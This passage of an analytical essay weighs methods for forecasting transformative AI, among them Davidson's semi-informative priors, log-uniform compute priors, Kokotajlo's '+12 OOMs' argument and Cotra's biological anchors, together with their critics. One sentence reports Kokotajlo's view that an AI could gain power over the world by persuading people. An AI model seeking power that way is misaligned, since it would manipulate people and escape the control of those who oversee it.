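*L* is the number of researchers, *δ* is a constant, and *φ* describes how existing technology affects further progress. Past discoveries make new ones easier if *φ* is above zero and harder if it is below zero. Economists have evidence that *φ* is less than 1, because the number of researchers grew exponentially through the twentieth century while technology improved at a roughly constant percentage rate. In that case, the level of technology *A* is proportional to *R*^(1/(1 − *φ*)), where *R* is the total of researcher-years so far. Each 1% increase in *R* then improves technology by a fixed percentage,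 which is about 2% if *φ* = 0.5. If each 1% improvement in technology is equally likely to produce AGI, so is each 1% increase in research.

The other reason is that counting single researcher-years gives strange results when a field grows exponentially. If research grows by 11% a year, each year adds about 11% to all the research done before it. After a long run of failures, the formula therefore gives about a 10% chance of success in the next year (0.11/1.11), even if the failures have lasted a thousand years. Counting percentages avoids this. It can also be more cautious, since counting single researcher-years with Laplace's 50% for the first attempt gives a 71% chance of AGI by 2036.

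The economic evidence supports only the part of the argument about how research turns into technology. The step from technology to AGI also assumes that every 1% improvement in technology has the same chance of producing AGI. Davidson justifies this assumption on the grounds that nobody knows how many orders of magnitude of effort AGI will take, so someone who thinks the required effort lies within a narrow range has no reason to accept it. The support is weaker for compute, because Davidson substitutes compute for research in the same equation and describes the result as a toy model.

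### The reviewers' objections

Davidson published the report together with three academic reviews and replies to them. The economist Robin Hanson (2020) begins *Review of "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* by complaining that some mathematical papers scatter their key assumptions, so readers have to dig for them. He says a good paper makes its assumptions clear in the abstract and introduction, so a reader who trusts the author can skip the rest.

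The complaint is partly justified here. Davidson's opening summary lists 4%, 8% and 15% in one table, and a reader would naturally assume that only the unit differs. The late start date that helps produce the 15% appears in a note to the table. The normal growth rate of 4.3% and the exchange rate of five, both needed to reproduce the results, appear much later. But Davidson does state all three assumptions, and provides a calculator in which readers can enter their own values.

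Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist, called the report the most serious attempt at such a forecast he had seen, but said he wouldn't bet money on its conclusions. He suspected that further thought would keep turning up relevant factors, as it had with researcher-years and compute. Davidson agreed that the report probably leaves things out and should count as one perspective among several.

This objection matters for the choice of unit. Davidson found that adding each of two new units raised the estimate, but both measure inputs that were growing unusually fast. A unit that grows slowly, such as the share of the economy that AI has automated, would lower the average. Even with equal weights, the average depends on which units somebody thought to include.

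Halpern also objected to expressing so much uncertainty as a single probability. He would keep several probability distributions, attach a weight to each, and choose the action with the smallest weighted regret in the worst case. Davidson replied that the report was meant to be a simple first analysis, and worked through what Halpern's rule might imply. Suppose that investing in AI safety is worth 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far off, while not investing is worth 1 either way. Of five equally weighted models, only one expects AGI to be near. Investing is then worth 0.6 on average, so a forecaster who goes by averages does not invest. Under Halpern's rule they do, because not investing could turn out 2 worse than the alternative, while investing could turn out only 1 worse. The earliest forecast can therefore determine the decision, as it can under the cautious rule for ranges of probabilities,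 so abandoning averages would make it more important to decide which units to include.

Another objection is that AGI surely won't come from a series of independent attempts with a constant chance of success. Some steps have to wait for others, and Halpern thought that the odds should change after each breakthrough. Davidson discusses this most fully in the reply to the philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, who also thought the reported figures were too precise. Davidson answers that the results depend mainly on the inputs, and that using another reasonable model with similar inputs would change the results by less than a factor of two.

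Davidson tests the case where AGI requires several independent tasks, keeping the chance of AGI in the first century of research at about 25%. The probability of AGI by 2036, counting calendar years, rises from 4.2% to 5.4% with two tasks and to 6.9% with a hundred. Requiring more tasks makes early success much less likely, so more of the 25% falls in later years.

That test assumes that the forecaster has no idea how many tasks remain. If they know that three independent tasks are still unsolved after 64 years, the probability is 0.8%, even with Laplace's generous 50% for each task's first attempt. Davidson considers independence an aggressive assumption, since whatever solves one task may help with another. Still, the answer to Hájek and Strasser holds only for a forecaster who ignores what AI can and cannot yet do. Davidson acknowledged in 2021 that ignoring this made the near-term probabilities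 too high. Such a forecaster would also have missed all the progress since then.

None of these objections implies that the estimate is too high or too low overall. Halpern thought it would be a reasonable choice if a single estimate had to be given.

### Is the unit a hidden assumption?

Davidson states the choice of unit openly and says, even in the short summary for Open Philanthropy, that fast current growth raises the probabilities for the next few decades. A threshold of 10% by 2036 still depends on that choice. The choice has some justification, but the exchange rate and the equal weights are much less justified than counting percentages. With central inputs, this choice of unit brings the forecast date closer.

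Going back to counting years, as a critic might suggest, would not avoid assumptions about what drives progress. Counting years treats 1957 and 2019 as equally good attempts at AGI, even though about 22,400 people published AI research in 2019. If there were ten researchers in 1956, an illustrative figure that Davidson uses, the field had grown more than 2,000-fold by 2019.

Hardly anyone would count every year equally over longer periods, because people seven thousand years ago made little progress towards AGI. If we start counting in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have wanted to automate their work since then, a first-trial probability of 1/300 gives only a 0.2% chance of AGI by 2036. When Davidson weights each year by world population, economic growth or technological progress, the period before 1956 counts as only 139 to 220 modern years, and the probability rises back to about 3%.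 If we should weight the years before 1956 by effort, we should probably weight the years since then the same way.

Under Davidson's conversion, years and researcher-years give the same forecast when a field grows by 4.3% a year. Using years for AI therefore assumes either that the field is growing at this ordinary rate or that extra growth doesn't help.

There are reasonable grounds for the denial. Some research has to happen in sequence, so a thousand people can't always do in one year what ten could do in a hundred. Davidson's percentage unit leaves out this benefit of spreading work over time. It may also count growth twice. If the successful fields behind the 1/300 were growing quickly, their record already includes the effect of growth. Davidson checks this by doubling the normal growth rate to 8.6%, near the top of the range for individual fields, and the researcher-year figure falls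 from 8% to 5%. A forecaster who believes the comparison fields grew as fast as AI should keep the 4%.

Counting in percentages doesn't favour early dates indefinitely, either. The number of researchers cannot grow exponentially for ever, and once it levels off, each further 1% increase in total researcher-years takes longer than the last. If AI research grew by 4.3% a year until 2100 and then stayed the same size, Davidson's researcher-year model would give a 41% chance that AGI takes more than 1.2 million years, compared with about 0.02% in the calendar-year model.

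## Does spreading belief over powers of ten of compute favour early dates?

In Davidson's model, each increase in compute is another attempt that may fail. A forecaster can instead suppose that TAI needs a fixed but unknown amount of compute, put a log-uniform prior on that amount, and use the growth of compute to convert orders of magnitude into years.

Suppose the requirement lies somewhere in the twenty orders of magnitude above today's largest training run. Each order of magnitude then gets 5%, which is roughly what *Bio Anchors* gives it. If effective compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, ten years cover 10 × log₁₀ *g* orders of magnitude, so

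P(TAI within ten years) = 5% × 10 × log₁₀ *g*.

In forecasters' models from the early 2020s, effective compute grew by a factor of around 2.4 a year. At that rate, ten years cover 3.8 orders of magnitude, and the probability is 19%. At the more recent estimate of a factor of 10.7 a year, ten years cover 10.3 orders of magnitude, and the probability is 51%.

The faster rate may not last. If it holds for four years and growth then drops to 2.4-fold a year, the decade covers 6.4 orders of magnitude. Growth could also drop further, to one order of magnitude per decade, about the pace of Moore's law (the long-running trend of improvement in computer chips).

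| Growth of effective compute | Orders of magnitude in ten years | TAI within ten years | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4-fold a year throughout | 3.8 | 19% | 26 years |
| 10.7-fold a year throughout | 10.3 | 51% | just under 10 years |
| 10.7-fold for four years, then 2.4-fold | 6.4 | 32% | about 20 years |
| 10.7-fold for four years, then tenfold per decade | 4.7 | 24% | 63 years |

All four forecasters are equally ignorant of how much compute TAI needs. If a short burst of growth is followed by near-stagnation, each of the next four years gets about 5% of the probability and each later year gets 0.5%. The next four years are then the most likely ones, although almost four-fifths of the probability comes after them. Compared with steady 2.4-fold growth, this pattern gives a higher probability of TAI in the next ten years but a median 37 years later.

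### Growth that has to slow down

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues for short timelines in "From GPT-4 to AGI", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He used to think it was a fallacy to single out this decade, because uncertainty about what AGI requires should spread the probability over many years. He now thinks the uncertainty should be over orders of magnitude of effective compute, and he expects the industry to cross more than ten of them this decade. Moore's law in its heyday delivered 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude per decade.

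Much of this growth can happen only once. Companies can raise their spending on a computing cluster from millions of dollars to $100 billion or perhaps $1 trillion, but after that spending can't grow much faster than the economy. Designers can make chips faster by specialising them for AI, but only until the chips are fully specialised. Hiring more researchers speeds up progress in algorithms, but eventually most suitable people will already work on AI. Aschenbrenner is least sure about this last limit.

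In Limitless' *Dwarkesh Patel*, podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives a similar deadline. He says that by 2028, or 2030 at the latest, fourfold yearly growth will run into shortages of energy and advanced chip factories and take too large a share of GDP. Spending has not slowed yet. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic was spending close to $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in 2023. Another two and a half years of fourfold growth would take it past $1 trillion a year, so it is reasonable to expect a slowdown around 2030.

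Aschenbrenner concludes that the most likely year for AGI is late this decade, and allows that people can reasonably disagree about the median. With a flat prior, the most likely year doesn't depend on the length of the range. If the range were forty orders of magnitude instead of twenty, the years of fastest growth would still be the most likely, though each would get half as much probability. But "the most likely year is soon" is a much weaker claim than "AGI is likely soon". Situational Awareness relies on other evidence for the stronger claim that AI is on course for AGI by 2027. It compares GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-schooler, and expects another jump of the same size.

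The argument also implies that if TAI doesn't arrive during the fast years, it is unlikely to arrive soon after them. If growth in compute falls to one order of magnitude per decade after four years, about sixteen orders of magnitude remain at that point. The next decade covers one of them, so the probability that TAI arrives in that decade is about 6%. Aschenbrenner accepts this, and says that if the present scale-up doesn't produce AGI in five to ten years, AGI may be a long way off.

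### Why powers of ten, and how many?

Spreading belief evenly over FLOP, instead of over powers of ten, would be absurd. If the requirement is between 10^23 and 10^43 FLOP, 90% of the probability would fall on the highest order of magnitude, and the lowest ten together would get about one part in ten billion. A log-uniform prior avoids this and gives the same answer whether the forecaster counts single operations or trillions of them.

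Defenders of spreading belief over powers of ten consider it a good first guess for any number whose size is uncertain by many factors of ten. If a task is possible with 10^43 FLOP but not with 10^23, they would start with even odds that 10^33 is enough. They add that in computer science, learning of a very slow method is often a sign that a much faster one exists, and that reductions on the scale of going from 10^40 to 10^30 are routine.

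Critics reply that a limit on the compute one method needs is little evidence about another method. Re-running evolution by brute force might produce AGI with an enormous amount of compute, while neural networks might stop improving long before that point and never produce it. A prior that spreads the probability for evolution evenly down to today's compute would then give a real chance of success to runs of evolution far too small to work. This is a good objection to treating the prior as a finding about any particular method, but its defenders offer it only as a starting point for someone who knows nothing except the two ends of the range.

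The logarithm is not always the right scale. One defender of the log-uniform prior would abandon it for a range from 2^(2^10) to 2^(2^100) operations, where it puts the median at about 2^(2^99). They would guess about 2^(2^50) instead, which amounts to spreading belief evenly over the logarithm of the logarithm. For a range from 10^23 to 10^43, the same switch only moves the median from 10^33 to about 10^31.

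The ends of the range matter much more. At 10.7-fold growth, the probability for the next ten years is 51% if the range spans twenty orders of magnitude, 86% if it spans twelve and 26% if it spans forty. *Bio Anchors* takes its upper end from an estimate of the computation done by evolution, but a forecaster who claims only ignorance has no reason to stop there. They also have no reason to be certain that compute within the range will be enough. If they allow a 20% chance that it won't be enough, the 51% falls to 41%.

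The lower end of the range has a less obvious effect. Suppose a forecaster set up the twenty orders of magnitude in 2020, starting from GPT-3, and effective compute has grown 10.7-fold a year since. About six orders of magnitude have passed without TAI, so the whole probability now falls on the other fourteen. The forecaster then gives a 74% chance of TAI within ten more years at the same pace, compared with 51% for someone who sets up a new range of twenty today. Unlike in Davidson's model, each failure makes the next order of magnitude more likely to succeed, because the forecaster is sure that TAI will arrive within the range and fewer orders of magnitude remain. If both forecasters had initially reserved half their probability for requirements beyond the range, the figures would be 30% and 26%.

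Sometimes a forecaster has only an upper limit on the compute required and must judge how far below it the real requirement lies. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* estimates how much compute would be enough to train a model to emulate human reasoning. Since someone may find a way to automate that reasoning with less compute, it moves its estimates towards 10^25 FLOP, keeping five-sevenths of the distance in orders of magnitude. An estimate of 10^35 becomes roughly 10^32, which brings the date forward by almost three years at 10.7-fold annual growth, or by seven and a half at 2.4-fold. The possibility of a method that needs less compute justifies some reduction, but the choice of five-sevenths is a judgement.

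### A trillion times more compute

Daniel Kokotajlo's *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021) also argues from an upper limit. Kokotajlo asks readers to imagine that the computers of 2020 suddenly become a trillion times faster, which is twelve orders of magnitude (OOMs), with memory and bandwidth to match. What could AI developers build with the ideas they already had, and how likely is it that the result would be TAI? Starting from GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP, this allows training runs of about 10^35. The post describes five systems:

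- OmegaStar, a brain-sized version of AlphaStar (a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II), trained on tens of thousands of different games
- Amp(GPT-7), a vastly larger successor to GPT-3, with many copies organised to work together
- Crystal Nights, a re-run of evolution with artificial creatures
- Skunkworks, which designs new technology by searching through huge numbers of detailed simulations
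- Neuromorph, a model of a scanned brain in which machine learning fills in what the scan missed

Kokotajlo puts the probability of TAI in this imaginary world at 80% to 90%. The median estimate in *Bio Anchors* is about the amount of compute available in that world, which implies a probability of 50%. Critics questioned whether the systems would be powerful enough, and one pointed out that a game lasts thousands of moves while taking over the world might require planning over billions of steps, which would add several orders of magnitude to the compute needed. Kokotajlo expected much of the skill to carry over from shorter games, and thought an AI could gain power by persuading people, without controlling robots.

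Kokotajlo argued that if a trillion times more compute (+12) would probably be enough, a million times more (+6) has a substantial chance of being enough too. He did not expect anyone to reach +12 soon, but +6 could come much sooner. If the total probability below +12 in the *Bio Anchors* distribution is raised from 50% to 80% and the shape of that part is kept the same, Kokotajlo calculated that the median date moves to the late 2030s.

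Three reviewers at first took the post to mean that the extra compute would arrive soon. After Kokotajlo corrected this, they still objected to the step from 12 extra orders of magnitude of compute to 6, because all five systems need about a trillion times more compute and so are evidence only about that amount. One reviewer compared the argument to a plan for making something with 10^12 dollars, which gives no reason to think that 10^6 dollars would be enough.

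Kokotajlo replied with an example in which you hear that someone is building a bridge. You have no idea how much steel it needs, so you spread your belief evenly over the powers of ten from 10^2 to 10^9 tons. Then you learn that the longest bridge in the world took 450,000 tons, which rules out the top four powers of ten. You share their probability among all the remaining amounts instead of moving it all to the largest ones, so the chance that the bridge needs only 10^2 or 10^3 tons rises from 25% to 50%.

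This is right about the bridge, but another participant used two coins to show that it doesn't always work. You score 1 if the first coin lands heads. If it lands tails, you score 2 when the second coin is heads and 3 when it is tails. The chances of scoring 1, 2 and 3 are 50%, 25% and 25%. You then learn that the second coin landed heads, which rules out a 3. Sharing out its 25% between the other two scores in proportion to their chances would raise the chance of a 1 to 67%. The correct answer is still 50%, because the two coins are independent.

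### Who is right about the step to +6?

Suppose three readers each think there is a 50% chance that twelve more orders of magnitude of compute would be enough, and the post persuades each of them to raise this to 80%.

The first reader splits the original 50% equally between "six or fewer" and "seven to twelve", and finds nothing in the post that favours either. Both shares therefore rise equally, and the chance that six are enough goes from 25% to 40%.

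The second reader starts with the same split for a different reason. They think there is a 25% chance that somebody will soon have a new idea that makes six orders of magnitude enough. If nobody does, they give present methods a one in three chance of working by +12. After reading the post, they raise that one in three to nearly three in four. But the post gives them no information about new ideas, so they keep the chance that six will be enough at 25%.

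The third reader updates in the same way as the first but started with only 5% on six or fewer.

| Reader's view before the post | Six or fewer, before | Six or fewer, after | Seven to twelve, after | More than twelve, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split below +12 | 25% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Early success needs a new idea | 25% | 25% | 55% | 20% |
| Early success very unlikely | 5% | 8% | 72% | 20% |

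Examples at +12 can therefore affect +6, contrary to what the reviewers claimed, but Kokotajlo's redistribution is right only for readers who have no separate reasons for their view of +6. In every row, most of the final probability for +6 was there before the reader heard of any of the five systems. Kokotajlo conceded that readers are not completely ignorant and that the post did little to show how to distribute the probability below +12. The post could even lower the probability for +6, because its calculations for Crystal Nights suggest that a version with only six more orders of magnitude of compute would fail.

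Kokotajlo also argued against distributions with a sharp peak. Suppose someone accepts 80% by +12 but wants to give only 20% by +6. They could give 1% to the first order of magnitude, 2% to the second and so on up to 12% for the twelfth, then very little to the thirteenth. Kokotajlo asked how anyone so ignorant about AI could be so much more confident in +11 than in +13. One reviewer answered that if a trillion times more compute fails, something deeper must be wrong and ten times more is unlikely to help. That explains a drop after +12, but not why the probability should rise so steeply before it. The five systems would work almost as well with +11 or +10, so twelve has no special importance. Kokotajlo's argument against sharp peaks supports the modest conclusion better than the redistribution does. Someone who accepts the 80% will find it hard to go far below 20% for +6 without a particular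 reason to expect a late peak, so the third reader needs such a reason.

Since 2021 the disagreement about +6 has become much less important than whether the 80% was justified. If effective compute has grown 10.7-fold a year, the industry has now crossed about six orders of magnitude since GPT-3 without producing TAI. Assuming developers have already got everything they can out of those six, ruling out "six or fewer" leaves the first reader with a 67% chance that the next six are enough, the second with 73% and the third with 78%. The reader who was most doubtful about early success in 2021 should therefore now be the most confident about the next six.

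### How would anyone know what a trillion times more compute can do?

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who wrote a long report on the risk of power-seeking AI, tried to answer Kokotajlo's question in stages, using numbers he said he was making up as he went along. He gave scaled-up models in the style of GPT-7 a 35% chance of being enough. If they failed, he gave OmegaStar-style training a 40% chance, which adds 26 points. If that failed too, he gave everything else a 10% chance, which adds another 4. The total is 65% for a training run of 10^35 FLOP. For 10^29 FLOP, which is +6, he guessed 25%. He subtracted 5 points for the engineering, data collection and fundraising that developers would have to complete first, which left about 20% by 2030 if Kokotajlo was right about how fast compute would grow.

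Carlsmith worried that much of the argument's force comes from how enormous a trillion sounds. Large numbers impress people even though they have no tested sense of what a trillionfold increase in compute does to an AI system. He suggested trying the same exercise on earlier periods, without using hindsight.

Davidson counts nearly eighteen orders of magnitude of growth in compute from 1956 to 2020, which allows a rough test. A trillionfold increase is twelve orders of magnitude, so this growth amounts to about one and a half of them. If each had an 80% chance of producing AGI, the chance of reaching 2020 without it would have been about 9%. A forecaster who always gives a trillionfold increase 80%, whatever the starting point, would therefore have done badly.

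Carlsmith thought the present era might well be different. Compute was approaching estimates of what the brain uses, systems like GPT-3 and AlphaStar already worked, and experiments showed that models improved predictably as they got larger. These are good reasons to assign more probability to the next trillionfold increase in compute than to earlier ones, but they rest on facts about AI rather than on uncertainty, as does Chappell's case for counting breakthrough periods.

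## Is compute what the arrival of transformative AI is waiting for?

Anyone who converts orders of magnitude into years assumes that TAI will arrive when someone can afford the compute for it. Ajeya Cotra examined this assumption at length in *Bio Anchors*, her report for Open Philanthropy. She asked when an AI project could first afford to train a single model whose many copies would amount to TAI. Most of her compute estimates start from the human brain, the only general intelligence we know of.

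### Six estimates of the compute

Joe Carlsmith had estimated that the brain does the equivalent of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. The middle of this range comes from about 10^15 synapses, each passing on roughly one signal per second at about one FLOP per signal. Cotra added an order of magnitude because engineers' designs tend to be less efficient than evolution's, and so arrived at 10^16 FLOP per second for a model that thinks at human speed.

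Training such a model takes far more compute than running it. Scott Alexander's 2022 review *Biological Anchors* estimates that training takes about *H* × 10^30 FLOP, where *H*, the horizon, is roughly how many seconds of work it takes to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. For a model learning to write good books, the horizon is short if that mostly means writing good sentences, but it may be years if only a finished book shows whether the model is improving. Cotra considered short horizons (up to 1,000 seconds), medium ones (up to a million seconds, or 12 days) and long ones (up to a billion seconds, or 32 years).

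She added three other comparisons. The lifetime anchor multiplies the brain's 10^15 FLOP per second by the 10^9 seconds between birth and age 32. The result is only 10^24 FLOP, about ten times what GPT-3 took to train. Cotra raised it to 10^28, partly because such a low figure implied that existing systems might already be transformative. The evolution anchor multiplies the 10^16 seconds since neurons appeared by 10^20 animals alive at any time and 10^5 FLOP per second for each, as if every animal were a nematode worm. For the genome anchor, she assumed a model with brain-like processing power but only as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes.

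The medians below come from Epoch AI's summary of the report and the weights from Alexander's review.

| Anchor | Comparison | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation up to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network with feedback within 17 minutes | 10^32 | 20% |
| Genome | A genome-sized set of adjustable numbers, with long horizons | 10^33 | 10% |
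| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network with feedback within 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network with feedback within 32 years | 10^37 | 15% |
| Evolution | All computation by animals with neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

(Epoch AI swaps the weights of the short and long horizons.) The last 10% covers the possibility that all six estimates are much too low. The combined distribution runs from about 10^24 to 10^50 FLOP.

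### From compute to dates

All these figures assume the algorithms of 2020. A training run that needs *R* FLOP with those algorithms becomes affordable in the first year when

*S* × *F* × *A* ≥ *R*,

where *S* is the most that anyone will spend on a run, *F* is the number of FLOP a dollar buys, and *A* is the gain from better algorithms since 2020. Cotra forecast each of them:

- A dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP in 2020. This doubles every 2.5 years until it has risen by six orders of magnitude.
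- Better algorithms halve the compute for a given result every two to three years, up to a limit that varies between anchors.
- Spending on the largest run reaches $1 billion in 2025 and then doubles every two years, up to 1% of the largest economy's GDP.

In 2020, a training run of 10^33 FLOP would have cost $10 quadrillion. If algorithms improve at the middle rate, the cost falls to about $150 billion by 2040. Developers would then be willing to spend about $180 billion, so 2040 is the first year they could afford the run. They could afford a run a hundred times larger six or seven years later.

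Across all the anchors, Cotra's forecast gives a 10% chance of TAI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Her probabilities for nearby dates vary widely with the inputs. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists her probability for 2036 as 2% with conservative inputs, 18% with her best guesses and 45% with aggressive ones.

### Sufficient, bottleneck or upper bound?

Critics of *Bio Anchors* often run together three claims about compute:

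- **Sufficient:** with enough compute, developers could train TAI by methods close to those of 2020.
- **Bottleneck:** TAI will arrive at about the time the compute becomes affordable, because everything else will be ready by then and no much cheaper method will appear first.
- **Soft upper bound:** TAI will probably arrive by the time the compute becomes affordable, whether by this method or a cheaper one.

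A few possible futures show how they differ.

| What happens | Sufficient | Bottleneck | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone finds a much cheaper method first | Could be true | False | True |
| The compute arrives, but suitable training data takes decades longer | Could be true | False | False |
| Methods like those of 2020 stop improving, and nobody finds better ones | False | False | False |

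Cotra argued for the upper bound on the grounds that by the time developers can afford the brute-force route, somebody may well have built TAI "through that route or any cheaper route". Some of her technical advisers therefore thought her probabilities were too low. Cotra treated the probabilities as a rough central estimate because she saw other errors that would make them too high.

She expected the model to overstate the probability of TAI in the very short term, such as 2025, because a company that could pay for the compute might still lack datasets or need time for safety tests and regulation. She expected it to understate the probability for dates like 2075, because researchers would probably have found an entirely different path by then. The model leaves out datasets, safety tests and regulation, so anyone who takes a near-term probability from *Bio Anchors* should check whether those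 requirements will be met in time.

Karnofsky first worded the assumption as saying that enough compute "would be enough to develop transformative AI". He changed this to "transformative AI would (likely) follow" after a reader objected that it treated compute as the only ingredient rather than as the bottleneck. The reader argued that a company spending billions on compute can also afford data and researchers. For transformative AI to be delayed anyway, something other than compute would have to hold up every task that could transform the world, since success at any one of them would be enough. This reply is fair if money can buy what is missing, but not if what is missing is an idea nobody has had.

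### What if nobody knows the method?

Yudkowsky objects that the date of AGI depends on the available computing power, on what researchers know about intelligence, and on how much computing power AGI needs at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can extrapolate the available computing power from graphs, but they know almost nothing about how much of it AGI would need. In a passage that *Biological Anchors* quotes, he points out that the brain runs on about 20 watts. Nobody concludes that AGI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because computers and brains use energy differently. They use computation differently too, so he thinks the brain's FLOP are no more useful than its wattage for predicting when AGI will arrive.

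Karnofsky replied that he would take a forecast from wattage seriously if wattage had a track record like compute's. That would require AI to improve steadily as it used more power, and to reach insect-like abilities at roughly the power an insect's brain uses. His reply answers the analogy, but it shows only that compute is a useful guide for forecasting, not that it is the bottleneck.

Yudkowsky's main example is the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 estimated the brain's processing power at 10^13 operations per second and expected supercomputers to match it by about 2010. They reached that level in 2008, but AGI did not follow. Commenters under Yudkowsky's essay replied that he had misread Moravec, who expected the same power in a $1,000 computer by 2030 and wrote of "human equivalence in 40 years", or about 2028. Even so, matching the brain's processing power wasn't enough to produce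 AGI in 2008. Cotra's estimates already allow for this, because most of the compute she counts is for training.

She also allowed for better algorithms. Yudkowsky replies that new methods do more than reduce the compute that old ones need. If algorithmic progress only halved the compute needed every few years, someone using the techniques of 2006 could have matched AlphaGo, the program that beat top human players at Go, with just 8 to 16 times its compute, which he thinks is plainly false.

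Mark Xu, a commenter, defended the smooth trend. Xu argued that each algorithm gains little from more compute past some point, and that this point is higher for newer algorithms. On this account, progress looks smooth because researchers find the next algorithm soon after they have enough compute to use it. Vanessa Kosoy, another commenter, found it suspicious that one smooth relation between compute and performance would hold across very different algorithms.

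Kosoy also noticed that this defence supports some anchors better than others. If researchers can find algorithms at least as good as biology's, they should match biology's results with no more compute than biology used, so the evolution anchor could be an upper bound. But biology never trained a brain-sized artificial network by modern methods, so the argument doesn't cover the three horizon anchors, which carry 65% of the weight. Even the evolution anchor may be too low, because it includes only the computation inside animals, on the assumption that simulating their surroundings would add little.

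Yudkowsky's objection refutes the claim that compute is the bottleneck, since someone who finds a method that needs much less compute won't have to wait for the amount Cotra estimates. But such a method would bring TAI sooner, so the objection doesn't refute the upper bound. To attack the upper bound, he has to deny that compute is sufficient, as he did in 2021 when he suspected that the GPT design would stop improving not very far beyond GPT-3, however much compute it got.

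The evidence since then favours the view that compute is sufficient. Astral Codex Ten judged in 2026 that the scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size and training, had mostly held, and that the kind of shift Yudkowsky expected had not yet occurred. However, developers have also changed how they train models and now let them reason for longer before answering, so this record doesn't show what extra compute alone would have achieved.

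### Is the forecast only Moore's law?

The blogger nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's whole model comes down to assuming that Moore's law will continue. If computers keep getting cheaper for long enough, someone will eventually be able to afford any amount of compute, even enough to re-run evolution.

This is a serious problem for the forecast for 2100. Cotra's probability of transformative AI by then is 78%, but it falls to 34% if computers never improve. About three orders of magnitude of improvement raise it to 52%, and about four more bring it back to 78%. Hardware improvement therefore accounts for more than half of the probability.

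Over ten years the effect is much smaller. If the price of compute halves every 2.5 years, a decade of cheaper chips adds 1.2 orders of magnitude. At 5% of the probability per order of magnitude, that is 6 percentage points. Cotra's forecast for algorithms adds 6 more and growth in spending adds 7.5, for a total of about 20%. Someone who expects no improvement in hardware would still give TAI almost a 14% chance within ten years. The objection is therefore much weaker against the argument from broad uncertainty than against Cotra's claims about the whole century.

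Astral Codex Ten replies that Moore's law is one of many background assumptions, and that the model is still useful because it calculates a date from them. That is true, but the date is only as reliable as the growth rates used to calculate it.

### Single guesses for uncertain rates

Matthew Barnett points out in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* that Cotra spread her probability for the compute needed for transformative AI over more than twenty orders of magnitude, but used single guesses for compute prices, algorithmic progress and spending. She called these guesses "much more tentative and unstable" than her work on the anchors and encouraged readers to substitute their own, but her final probabilities don't include her uncertainty about them.

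Barnett also thought the guess about prices was too optimistic. Over the previous decade the price of compute had halved only about every 3.5 years, and Barnett gave an 80% chance that hardware would miss Cotra's milestones. Both corrections together make the forecast wider and later.

A commenter gave another reason to expect a slowdown. The cost of a leading chip factory doubles about every four years, while the world economy takes about 25 years to double. A factory that opened in 2020 cost $17 billion, so if both trends continued, a single factory would cost as much as the whole world produces in a year by about 2080. Another commenter replied that newer factories also make more chips, which has kept the cost per chip fairly steady. This limit matters more for forecasts for 2100 than for forecasts for the next ten years.

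The choice of rates can move the date by decades. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that replacing Cotra's inputs with superforecasters' median inputs moves the median date for TAI from 2050 to about 2090. However, effective compute has grown faster than Cotra expected.

Changing several inputs at once can also hide how much each one matters. Alexander gave the lifetime anchor more weight, slowed the fall in chip prices, cut the spending limit to a tenth and sped up algorithmic progress. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065, because these changes partly offset each other.

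Barnett is right that the forecast should include this uncertainty, but including it doesn't necessarily make the forecast later. As one commenter objected, a wider spread of growth rates makes both very early and very late dates more likely. If the forecaster spreads probability evenly over orders of magnitude of compute, the probability of TAI within ten years depends on the average number of orders of magnitude they expect the industry to cross in that time (as long as none of the possibilities runs past the end of the range).

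Cotra's rates cover about four orders of magnitude in ten years, which gives a probability of 20%. If the forecaster thinks two and six are equally likely, the average is still four and the probability doesn't change. If they think growth in orders of magnitude is equally likely to be half as fast or twice as fast, the possibilities are two and eight, so the average rises to five and the probability to 25%. Barnett's forecast is later because it assumes chip prices fall more slowly. Wider uncertainty alone would not have made it later.

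### What a bound can support

In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky accepts most of these criticisms. He thinks developers almost certainly won't build TAI by the brute-force training Cotra describes, and that compute probably isn't the only obstacle. He also thinks TAI could come much earlier or later for reasons her model leaves out. He uses the model to judge which probabilities would be hard to defend.

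Cotra projects that by 2060 developers could afford to train models ten times the size of a human brain on tasks that take huge amounts of computation to attempt even once. They would also have had about forty years to work on the other obstacles. Karnofsky would be mildly surprised if TAI had not arrived by then. On most topics he would express that as a probability of 60% to 65%, but he lowers it to 50% because he thinks people who predict TAI bear some burden of proof. He could understand an estimate of 25% or 75%, but not one outside that range.

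This is a good answer to critics who say that nobody will build TAI the way Cotra describes, because plentiful compute and forty years of research would help with many different methods. But the answer still depends on the other obstacles being overcome in that time. Cotra's calculation doesn't include those obstacles, so the 50% is Karnofsky's judgement about whether they will be.

An upper bound is much less helpful for the next ten years, because it limits how late TAI is likely to arrive but sets no minimum on the chance that it arrives early. Someone could accept a 50% chance of TAI by 2060 and put nearly all of that probability between 2040 and 2060.

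Karnofsky does defend at least a 10% chance by 2036, but for different reasons. Some of the smaller anchors would be affordable by then, and profits from AI might pay for more research, which would lead to better and more profitable AI. He also acknowledges that fifteen years might be too short to assemble the right data and training environments. This modest conclusion therefore depends on evidence that the smaller anchors are plausible and that the other inputs can be ready in time.

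### What has limited progress so far?

The historical case for compute, according to Epoch AI's summary, is that researchers had proposed many of the algorithms behind modern AI decades before they had enough compute to make them competitive. Carl Shulman adds that compute has grown by many orders of magnitude and the number of researchers by only a few. More compute also lets researchers run more experiments, so growth in compute has caused some of the progress in algorithms.

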